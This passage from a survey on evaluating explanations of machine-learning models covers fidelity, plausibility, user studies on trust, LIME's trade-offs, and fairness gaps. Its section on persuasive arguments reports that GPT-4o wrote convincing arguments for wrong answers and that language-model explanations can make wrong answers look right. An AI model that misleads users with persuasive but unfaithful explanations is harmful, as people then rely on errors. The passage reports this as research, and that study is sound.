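With errors of 2 and 8, the ratio is 0.25, so the counterfactual looks much more like an approved applicant than a refused one. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that reconstruction quality can differ between classes and that tiny changes to the input can affect it, so the score partly reflects flaws in the autoencoders. Resemblance to typical data is also an imperfect substitute for plausibility, because a real but unusual applicant would get a poor score even though a loan officer might easily believe the case.

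Another group of measures compares explanations for different classes. If a photograph contains a car and a dog, people expect the heatmaps for "car" and "dog" to highlight different regions, so less overlap gives a better score. This assumes that different answers have different evidence, which is reasonable for a photograph with two objects but not for a loan model that decides by income alone. Income is the reason for both approvals and refusals, so a correct explanation scores poorly if the measure ignores whether the influence was positive or negative.

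Researchers also compare an explanation with the output of another explanation method, often SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution using a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The comparison assumes that the reference method is right, or at least that methods which agree are likely to be right. But two methods may agree because they share a flaw. For example, if both measure a feature's influence by replacing its value with an average, both may mislead in the same way when the average produces an unrealistic input. Dembinsky and colleagues report this objection and count agreement between methods mainly as a measure of plausibility and only partly as a measure of fidelity.

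A related test trains several models on the same data and checks whether their explanations agree. The reasoning is that good explanations reflect patterns in the data and not the quirks of one model. However, two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, in which case faithful explanations should differ. For example, if one loan model relies on income and another on savings, which usually rise with income, identical explanations would be wrong for at least one of them.

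### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Researchers often call the reference for an overlap score the "ground truth". The term comes from prediction tasks, where it makes sense to treat human labels as correct. If annotators agree that a photograph shows a dog, a model that predicts "cat" is wrong. Jin and colleagues argue that it does not make sense to treat human annotations as correct in the same way when evaluating explanations. The correct explanation of why a model predicted "dog" depends on the model's decision process, and people may recognise dogs by different features from those the model uses.

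The largest group of metrics in the VXAI review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a ground truth. In 69 of these publications, the ground truth comes from people, either as rationales that annotators marked for this purpose or as existing object outlines that researchers reused. These comparisons test plausibility, so a faithful explanation scores badly if the model relied on a clue that the annotators overlooked.

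The other 50 use synthetic data, which researchers construct so that they know the reason for each label. They may insert a small patch into some images and train the model to change its answer whenever the patch appears. The patch is then the reason for the changed answer, and an explanation that highlights something else is wrong about the model. Comparing an explanation with the known reason can test fidelity if the data contain only one valid reason and the model learned it. Some synthetic datasets contain a second clue that also predicts the label, so they don't meet the first condition. Researchers can make it more likely that the model learned the intended reason by restricting the test to cases that it classifies correctly and with confidence.

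The same IoU formula can be used to compare an explanation with an annotator's marks, which measures agreement with a person, or with an inserted patch, which measures agreement with what changed the model's answer. If a paper reports only "overlap with the ground truth", readers cannot tell which it tested.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes four criteria for explanations in medical devices: consistency (similar inputs have similar explanations), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Its definition of plausibility is ambiguous. The abstract defines it as "how close the explanation is to the ground truth", which would include a comparison with an inserted patch. The main text defines it as alignment with a "human explanation provided as ground truth labels", which would exclude that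 comparison.

Their case study fits neither definition well. They used a neural network that detects lesions and 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. They compared heatmaps from Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network to see how much each contributes, and Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant patterns from the network's internal activity. They measured plausibility by using IoU to compare the most active area of each heatmap with the lesion's true position, and Ablation CAM scored higher.

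The lesion's position came from the simulation, so it was not a human explanation, and it did not establish what the detector relied on. The researchers had trained the detector on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on lesions of 5 mm to make its performance more variable. If the detector missed a lesion and reacted to other tissue, a faithful heatmap would highlight that tissue and get a low score. The comparison therefore shows how well each heatmap locates lesions. Because both methods explained the same detector, the difference in their scores comes from the methods, but it does not show which one describes the detector better. Lago and colleagues tested that separately by randomising parts of the network and by masking the area that each heatmap marked as most important. Ablation CAM did better on these fidelity tests as well as on plausibility.

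An explanation's plausibility and fidelity can differ. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this information has low plausibility and high fidelity. The researchers conclude that evaluators should assess the two criteria independently, but they also put plausibility before fidelity in their order of testing because an implausible explanation may offer no meaningful insight. They set no passing score for either criterion. An evaluator who stopped at the first failure would reject this heatmap before testing its fidelity, and would miss the evidence that the classifier was reading the wrong part of the image.

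## What simple and convincing explanations do for readers

Researchers have measured four effects of explanations on readers: understanding (whether they can apply the explanation or predict what the model will do), preference (which explanation they like better), trust (how far they believe the model), and the quality of the joint decision (how often a person working with the model gets the right answer). An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. A loan officer may like the explanation "approves incomes above 40,000" and trust the model more because of it, yet fail to predict that the model will refuse applicants from the excluded postcode.

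### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested what makes a set of rules hard to use. They wrote the rules by hand, such as one recommending dairy or vegetables to a customer in a certain mood and certain weather. The customers were aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge, and a parallel version replaced the meals with medicines. Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decide whether changing one fact would change the result.

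The researchers recruited 900 crowdworkers and analysed answers from the 367 who passed the practice questions and never took more than five minutes on an answer. They estimated how much time each kind of complexity added to a correct answer. The ranges below cover the meal and medicine versions.

| Addition to the rule set | Extra time per addition |
|---|---|
| One new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
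| One more term in the rules' conclusions | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more rule | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not statistically significant |

New concepts therefore slow readers down much more than extra rules do. Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out each time than when they gave it a name and defined it separately. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had unexpectedly found the same effect, using only the checking task. Naming a concept shortens the rules that use it, so in this case more compact rules take longer to read.

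None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues thought this was because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, by contrast, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found that answers were less accurate the more operations a model required. They had asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output for a given input and to say how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

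Participants in the alien experiments also rated how hard each explanation was to use, and they generally rated the ones that took longer as harder. This may show that people can judge which explanations suit them, but Lage and colleagues point out that participants earned more per hour when they finished quickly, so they had another reason to dislike slow tasks.

The alien experiments measured how well readers understood the explanation, since the rules themselves determined the correct answers. The bank's false one-condition rule would do very well in such a test, because anyone can apply it quickly and correctly. To find out whether readers understand a model, researchers have to compare the readers' predictions with the model's real outputs.

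### Few or many visible features

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, made this comparison in experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights, while for others the model was a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

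The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than even the people who saw no weights.

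Better understanding did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than participants given the eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because its predictions were more accurate than their adjusted ones. Those who saw the simple model's weights reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

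The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see this weight corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only a black box, even though the weight could have alerted them to the problem. The number of features made no strong difference. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

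Two further experiments suggest why. In one, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers also measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the eight-feature black box.

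In the other experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again made worse estimates when they saw the weights, but with it the difference almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the weights had probably distracted people from the odd apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price, which may have influenced their own estimate. All the participants were laypeople, so experienced estate agents might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

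### Whether people prefer simple explanations

According to Lage and colleagues, Lombrozo (2007) found that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. But an explanation with fewer causes is not always more probable. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. They could come from a single disease that affects one person in 1,000, or from two unrelated diseases that each affect one person in ten and cause one of the symptoms. One person in 100 has both common diseases, so before any further tests the explanation with two causes is ten times as probable.

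Fürnkranz and colleagues found no general preference for short rules in their crowdsourcing study. In the first experiment, participants gave 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered about the same number of cases. One pair, about mushrooms, offered a choice between "edible if it smells of anise" and a rule with four conditions about the gills, stalk, ring and spores. The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 if there is no link and positive if people favour the longer rule.

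Longer rules tended to be more convincing when they were about mushrooms (correlation 0.37) or the quality of life in cities (0.20). For rules about traffic accidents (0.05) and films (−0.01), the correlation between length and how convincing they were did not differ significantly from zero.

One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983. They told people about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The added detail made that answer fit Linda better, and people mistook this for a higher probability. Extra conditions in a rule may make it more convincing in the same way.

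People may also misread "and". "Friends and colleagues came to the party" usually includes friends who are not colleagues, but a rule with "and" applies only to cases that meet both conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with test questions that checked whether participants understood this. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities, with a correlation of −0.03, but for mushrooms the correlation only fell to 0.28, so misreading cannot fully explain the preference.

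In another of their experiments, participants saw how well each rule about films had performed. In one pair, the first rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the second for 53% of 55 films. The first figure is much more dependable because it comes from eighteen times as many films. Across all the pairs, however, participants' preferences correlated with the percentage (0.24) but not significantly with the number of films. Readers can therefore find a rule convincing because of a success rate based on very few cases.

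Readers' prior knowledge also matters, since a short explanation may suit a novice but seem incomplete to an expert. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred an explanation that listed the weight of every attribute for and against the diagnosis. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), 100 students rated larger models as more comprehensible on employment, a subject they were expected to know, and smaller models as more comprehensible on contact lenses, an unfamiliar subject.

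In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied people's preferences between equally good solutions to puzzles. The task was to pack items of different sizes into bins to fit in as much as possible, which resembles assigning patients to nurses with limited time. Each puzzle had several optimal solutions. In the main study, 73 participants saw pairs of these solutions and chose the one they found easier to understand.

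Participants tended to choose solutions close to those of a greedy method, which packs one item at a time and never looks ahead. They also preferred solutions displayed in order of size and, less strongly, solutions whose bins have simple contents, such as a few items that nearly fill the bin. Of these properties, only the simplicity of the contents resembles the usual counts of parsimony. Closeness to a greedy method is more like plausibility, because people often pack this way themselves and so recognise the result.

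Participants judged ease, and the experiment did not test whether they understood their chosen solution better. Response times gave little further support, since participants chose faster only when the two solutions differed more in how close they were to the greedy method. Pegler and colleagues suggest that software could use such properties to choose between equally good solutions. Following the reader's preference there does not make the solution worse, because every candidate is optimal. Choosing between two explanations of a model this way is rarely as safe, since the one that people prefer may be less faithful.

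### Longer explanations and confidence in the answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer text explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, which is evidence against the idea that simplicity builds trust. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

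In the main comparison, 179 participants saw long explanations, short ones, or a single sentence that gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34 words. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasoning.

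The extra confidence did not come with a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from their explanations.

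Wording had a more useful effect than length. Participants were less confident when the explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at recognising wrong answers. These models are several generations old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the effect of length concerns how people read.

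Detail can have a similar effect on professionals. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues on clinical decision support software. Very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether a language model could make people believe a wrong answer to an everyday question. They took 100 questions from Social IQA, a benchmark on social situations, and CommonsenseQA, a benchmark on general knowledge. One question asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. For each question, the researchers took the right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against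 each.

Participants read one argument or both and rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with ratings from an earlier study in which other people had seen the same answers without arguments.

| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, right | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
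| CommonsenseQA, right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

An argument in favour raised the rating of a wrong answer by almost half a point but lowered the rating of a right answer. Palta and colleagues suggest that right answers lost points because people find it odd when someone argues for the obvious, and take "this is plausible" to mean that it is no more than plausible. The arguments reduced the gap between right and wrong answers by over 40%, from 1.77 to 1.03 points on Social IQA and from 1.94 to 1.05 on CommonsenseQA, though participants still rated the right answers higher on average.

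Showing readers both arguments did not restore it, as the gap was 0.97 points on Social IQA and 1.46 on CommonsenseQA. These questions tested common sense, on which almost any adult is an expert, so readers might be persuaded even more easily on a subject they do not know. However, GPT-4o wrote the arguments on request, and they were not accounts of how it had reached an answer. The experiment therefore shows how persuasive such text can be, regardless of the model's own reasons.

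Herrewijnen and colleagues, citing Fan and colleagues (2026), describe a similar effect in which people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. This may make errors harder for users to notice. Ajwani and colleagues (2025) call this adversarial helpfulness, because the explanation makes an incorrect answer look correct.

### Trust in one decision and trust in the system

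*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* distinguishes two kinds of trust. Local trust is a user's trust in a single output, such as a doctor's belief that the model has classified a patient's tumour correctly. Global trust is trust in the system as a whole. Jin and colleagues argue that plausible explanations increase local trust but can damage global trust.

Their evidence on local trust comes from 35 neurosurgeons, who each classified brain tumours on 25 scans as high or low grade. The surgeons first gave their own judgement, then saw the model's answer with a heatmap and made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not.

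Jin and colleagues found that plausible heatmaps increased surgeons' agreement with the model, even after adjusting for how easy each scan was to grade. But agreement is an imperfect measure of trust. With only two possible grades, a surgeon who ignored the model would often agree with it by chance or because both were right.

Their claim about global trust rests on theories of trust between people, in which trust begins with the belief that the other party would suffer for letting us down. It deepens as that party's behaviour becomes predictable, and it is strongest when we believe that our interests are safe without supervision. If a system gives a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, the user can no longer predict when it will fail, and a single such case may do lasting damage to trust. This seems reasonable, but the surgeons' data cover single decisions and cannot show how trust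 in a system changes over months. Some users may also never discover the errors, and so keep trusting the system without good reason.

An explanation does not have to be plausible for readers to understand the model. Jin and colleagues describe a model that identifies a bee by the flower it sits on. A heatmap that marks the flower may only puzzle readers, but adding a caption that describes the marked features can help them see how the model reached its answer, even though most people would consider a flower poor evidence for a bee.

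### When a person and a model together do better than either alone

An ideal explanation would help a person accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, so that the two together could make better decisions than either would alone. Jin and colleagues prove two theorems about when this is possible. In their simplified setting, a person either accepts the model's suggestion or uses their own answer, and is more likely to accept the suggestion when the explanation is more plausible.

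Let m be the model's accuracy and h the person's accuracy. Let t be the probability that the person accepts a right suggestion and f the probability that they accept a wrong one. If the person's own answers are equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong, then

team accuracy = m × t + h × [m × (1 − t) + (1 − m) × (1 − f)]

Here, m × t is the share of cases in which the person accepts a right suggestion. The term in square brackets is the share in which they reject a suggestion, and h is their chance of being right in those cases.

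Theorem 1 covers explanations whose plausibility has no connection with whether the model is right. The person then accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often, so t and f are both equal to some number p, and the formula becomes

team accuracy = p × m + (1 − p) × h

The team's accuracy is a weighted average of the person's and the model's, so it can never exceed the higher of the two. If the model is more accurate than the person, more persuasive explanations bring the team closer to the model's accuracy, but the team can at best match the model deciding alone.

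Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the team can do better. For the formula above, they depend on the ratio of the person's odds of being right to the model's:

R = [h / (1 − h)] / [m / (1 − m)]

The team beats the model if (1 − t) / (1 − f) is less than R, and it beats the person if t / f is greater than R. Both conditions can hold only if t is greater than f, so the person must accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones, and usually by more than a small margin.

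If the model is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, R is 0.58. To beat the model, the person must reject its right suggestions less than 58% as often as its wrong ones.

| Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 79.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 79.4% |
| 90% | 80% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 50% | 85.8% |

In the third row, the person accepts right suggestions more often than wrong ones, but the team still does slightly worse than the model. The closer the two accuracies are, the easier it is for the team to gain. If they are equal, R is 1 and any preference for right suggestions is enough.

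It is uncertain whether existing explanations meet these conditions. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in plausibility between the explanations of right and wrong predictions, as in Theorem 1. In another evaluation, on grading brain tumours, they found correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions. Correlations this weak may or may not be enough to meet the conditions, depending on how strongly plausibility affects acceptance.

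Making all explanations more plausible can help a team do better than the person alone, so Jin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it has no benefit for the team's performance. In the apartment experiments, people would have estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better if they had followed the model, so more persuasive explanations would have helped them. Those explanations would also have made their estimate for the apartment with three bathrooms even worse.

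The formula has no term for fidelity. Even the random highlighting that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined could therefore meet both conditions, because it looks more convincing when the model is right.

Real users also don't always behave as the theorems assume. They may combine the model's answer with their own, and they may be least accurate on the questions where the model is also least accurate. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the same answer as the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but did not make the participants' own answers more accurate, because most of them did not know the subject well enough to find a better answer.

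## What a simplified explanation leaves out

An explanation much shorter than the model usually omits something, and many methods use a formula to decide what. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best known, LIME's formula, as a trade between fidelity and length. It adds a penalty for complexity to the surrogate's infidelity.

### How LIME trades fidelity for length

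To explain how a model classified a text, LIME makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random words. It runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the explanation's prediction of that output, and π(z) is the weight of the copy. The sum measures infidelity near the original text, and Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set this penalty to zero for explanations up to a fixed number of words, often ten, and to infinity for longer ones. Explanations therefore could not exceed the limit, however much fidelity another word would have added.

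A penalty of λ for each condition works more gradually, as the loan model shows. To keep the arithmetic simple, count every applicant equally and add up

share of decisions that disagree + λ × number of conditions

Suppose the bank's model approves 600 of its 1,000 applicants. The shortest possible explanation, "it approves everyone", has no conditions and is wrong about the model's decision for 40% of applicants. The income rule is wrong for 3%, and adding the postcode exception removes those errors.

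| Explanation | Disagreement | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.05 | Total if λ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| Approves incomes above 40,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | **0.08** | 0.43 |
| The same, except in the postcode | 0 | **0.02** | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The lowest total in each column is in bold. Including the postcode condition reduces disagreement by 0.03 but adds λ to the total, so the explanation with the lowest total omits it whenever λ is above 0.03. When λ is above 0.37, that explanation omits income as well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the λ in a similar formula as the error one would accept to have one fewer term. The total doesn't depend on what a term is about, so omitting an exception for one postcode changes it by the same amount as omitting a harmless rounding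 rule that affects equally many people.

LIME's weights can restore the postcode exception to the explanation. Suppose LIME explains the refusal of someone who lives in that postcode, and applicants from the same postcode get half of the total weight. The income rule is wrong for 60% of them, so its disagreement rises from 0.03 to 0.30, and a λ of 0.05 is no longer enough to remove the exception. Whether the explanation includes the postcode therefore also depends on how the researchers define closeness.

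An explanation that fits a model well near an input can still be wrong at the input itself. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME kept to its size limit but systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for the case it was explaining. They propose a method that must match that output exactly. LIME sometimes had a lower average error than their method, which they attributed to LIME not having to match that output. A lower average error does not help an applicant who wants to understand one decision.

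Some omissions occur because the features used in the explanation cannot represent what is missing, and lowering the penalty on complexity does not restore them. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains the label by the presence or absence of image patches, so it cannot show that the colour of the whole picture was the reason.

### What agreement with the model can detect

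Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, write a surrogate's agreement with the original model as

fidelity = (1 / N) × Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ))

where L scores the match between the two outputs for input xᵢ. If L is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the result is the percentage used for the loan model. For numerical outputs, researchers often use R², which compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a constant guess. As *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) explains, an R² of 1 means a perfect local fit, and a negative value means that the surrogate does worse than the constant.

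Both measures compare only outputs, so a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using different factors, as with the 20 lower earners in the postcode. Rudin gives the example of criminal justice models that predict whether someone will be arrested again, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a surrogate that uses race could imitate such a model fairly accurately but give "because they are black" as the reason for a predicted arrest. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and inferred that COMPAS depended on race, when COMPAS may depend only on factors that correlate with race. This would not make COMPAS fair, since its scores could still differ between groups, but it would change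 the explanation of why they differ.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a similar gap for LIME. When the researchers changed how they divided numerical features into ranges, LIME's attributions shifted while its R² stayed almost constant. They therefore treat R² as a diagnostic rather than a check that the attribution is valid.

Testing directly whether an explanation gives a model's real reasons requires a model whose reasons are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features when a short and faithful explanation exists, but it is weaker evidence about large networks, which may have no such explanation.

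### Fidelity plotted against size

Researchers can show the trade-off as a curve of the best agreement achievable at each explanation size. For the loan model, agreement is 60% with no conditions, 97% with one and 100% with two. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that raising the size limit never increases the lowest achievable error, because every explanation allowed under the old limit is still allowed. The curve for a particular method can still dip if the method fails to find the best explanation of each size.

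Choosing an explanation's size by stopping where the curve flattens can leave out an exception. The loan curve rises by 37 points with the first condition and by 3 with the second, so this method selects the income rule and omits the postcode exception, which lies entirely in the flat part of the curve.

Researchers can sometimes increase an explanation's fidelity without making it longer. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists an overly simple surrogate as one cause of low fidelity, along with poor sampling around the input and unsuitable features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) changed two of these, replacing LIME's linear surrogate with a nonlinear one and sampling closer to the input. The new method's error was lower than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the surrogate and how much from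 the sampling.

### Errors concentrated in one group

An average fidelity of 97% could mean that every kind of applicant has a 3% risk of a wrong explanation, or that all the wrong explanations are for applicants in one group. Balagopalan and colleagues distinguish these cases by subtracting the fidelity for the group where it is lowest from the overall fidelity. For the loan explanation, this gap is 97 − 40 = 57 percentage points.

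They looked for such gaps in real data on incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. For each dataset they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, and explained both with two local methods (LIME and SHAP) and two global surrogates. LIME's overall fidelity was above 85% throughout. But for the network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. For the logistic regression on the same data the gap was only 2 points, probably because LIME's linear surrogates suit a linear model. LIME's gaps were below 1 point in the intensive-care and criminal justice data, so high average fidelity does not always come with a large gap.

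Shortening the explanations to fewer features tended to widen the gaps between groups for both local methods, while the pattern was less regular for the global surrogates. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its scores then add up to the model's output by construction, but a gap appeared when it used fewer. The group with the worst explanations was not always a minority. Giving extra weight to the cases that a first surrogate had got wrong reduced but did not eliminate LIME's gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) examined six explanation methods with different measures and also found that some were more prone to group disparities than others.

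Such gaps can make a discriminatory model look fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that when an explanation's average error differs between two groups, it misstates the difference in their approval rates by exactly that amount. The bank's model approves 600 of the 950 applicants outside the postcode (63%) and none inside, a difference of 63 points. The income rule predicts the same 63% outside but 60% inside, a difference of 3 points. It has no error outside the postcode but overstates approvals inside by 60 points, so it hides 60 of the 63 points. Readers may not notice the discrimination. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), students in one experiment considered equally biased decisions fairer when they saw a simplified decision tree.

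### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Ribeiro and colleagues remarked that a completely faithful explanation often has to be the complete description of the model. Rao turns this idea into a theorem using Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. The model f and the explanation g are both functions that give an output for every input.

**Complexity Gap Theorem.** If K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the machine that runs the programs, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

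Suppose that g gave the same output as f for every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer than that one, and K(f) ≤ K(g). But g is simpler than f by assumption, so the two must differ on at least one input.

The Complexity Gap Theorem guarantees that a simpler explanation disagrees with the model on at least one input, but not that disagreements are common or important. The only disagreement might be on an input that no real applicant would ever submit. Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have some error on average, but this is false if all the disagreements are on inputs that never occur. Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error together. The theorem alone cannot support this conclusion, since one wrong prediction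 in a billion is negligible for most purposes.

A large network may also have a short description, because K(f) measures the complexity of the function the network computes, regardless of how many parameters the network has. A network with a billion parameters might have learned exactly the bank's rule. A program of a few lines would then compute the same function, and the two-condition explanation would be perfect. Rao also proves that a simple function always has an equally simple explanation with no error. In practice it is hard to know whether a network's function is simple, because no general procedure can compute K(f).

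A short program also doesn't have to be readable. A few lines of code can generate numbers that look random, and someone who reads the code may still be unable to predict the next number. Finally, the theorem covers only explanations that make a prediction for every input. "Outside this postcode, the model approves incomes above 40,000" is simpler than the full rule but still true, because it covers only inputs from outside the postcode.

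### Several short explanations for one decision

A short explanation can be true and still leave out other reasons that would have been enough to produce the same output. Koriche and colleagues define a sufficient reason as a set of features whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either a high income or large savings. An applicant with both has two sufficient reasons, each a single condition. If the bank mentions only income, the applicant may believe that the loan would have been refused without it, although the savings alone would have secured approval.

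The number of such explanations can grow quickly when inputs are redundant. If a bank runs ten checks and approves anyone who passes at least five, any five passes are a sufficient reason for approval. An applicant who passes all ten has 252 different sufficient reasons with five conditions each. They are all the same length, so a reader cannot use parsimony to choose between them, and a reader who judges by plausibility will prefer whichever five seem most natural. If one of the ten checks is whether the applicant lives in a favoured postcode, 126 of the 252 explanations leave it out. The bank could always give one of those to applicants who pass everything, and each would be true. The postcode would appear only in explanations for approved applicants who passed exactly four of the other checks.

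Two methods that name different features may therefore both be right. In Rudin's example, by contrast, the surrogate used a feature that the model did not. Changing the inputs can distinguish these cases. When income is low, changing savings can change the output of the second bank's model, whereas changing only race does not change the output of a model that never uses race.

Strict sufficient reasons are often long, and shortening them reduces fidelity. In a loan example from Koriche and colleagues, it takes six conditions to guarantee approval. If the bank reports only two of them, income and the ratio of debt to income, it would still refuse 2% of the applicants who meet both. That figure is an average over whichever applicants the researchers sample, so it can hide a badly served group, as the 3% did.

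### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

Researchers who study the inside of a network also simplify it, for example by keeping only the strongest patterns in its internal activity. They can then run the simplified network and check whether its outputs match the original's. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether outputs that match on familiar data also match on new data.

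Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the right closing bracket in strings such as "([]){}", in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks learned a method that people can follow. The first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second finds the most recent bracket that is still open by comparing lists of numbers that represent the positions in the string. They reduced these lists to a few dimensions, chosen to preserve as much as possible of the variation in 1,000 training strings.

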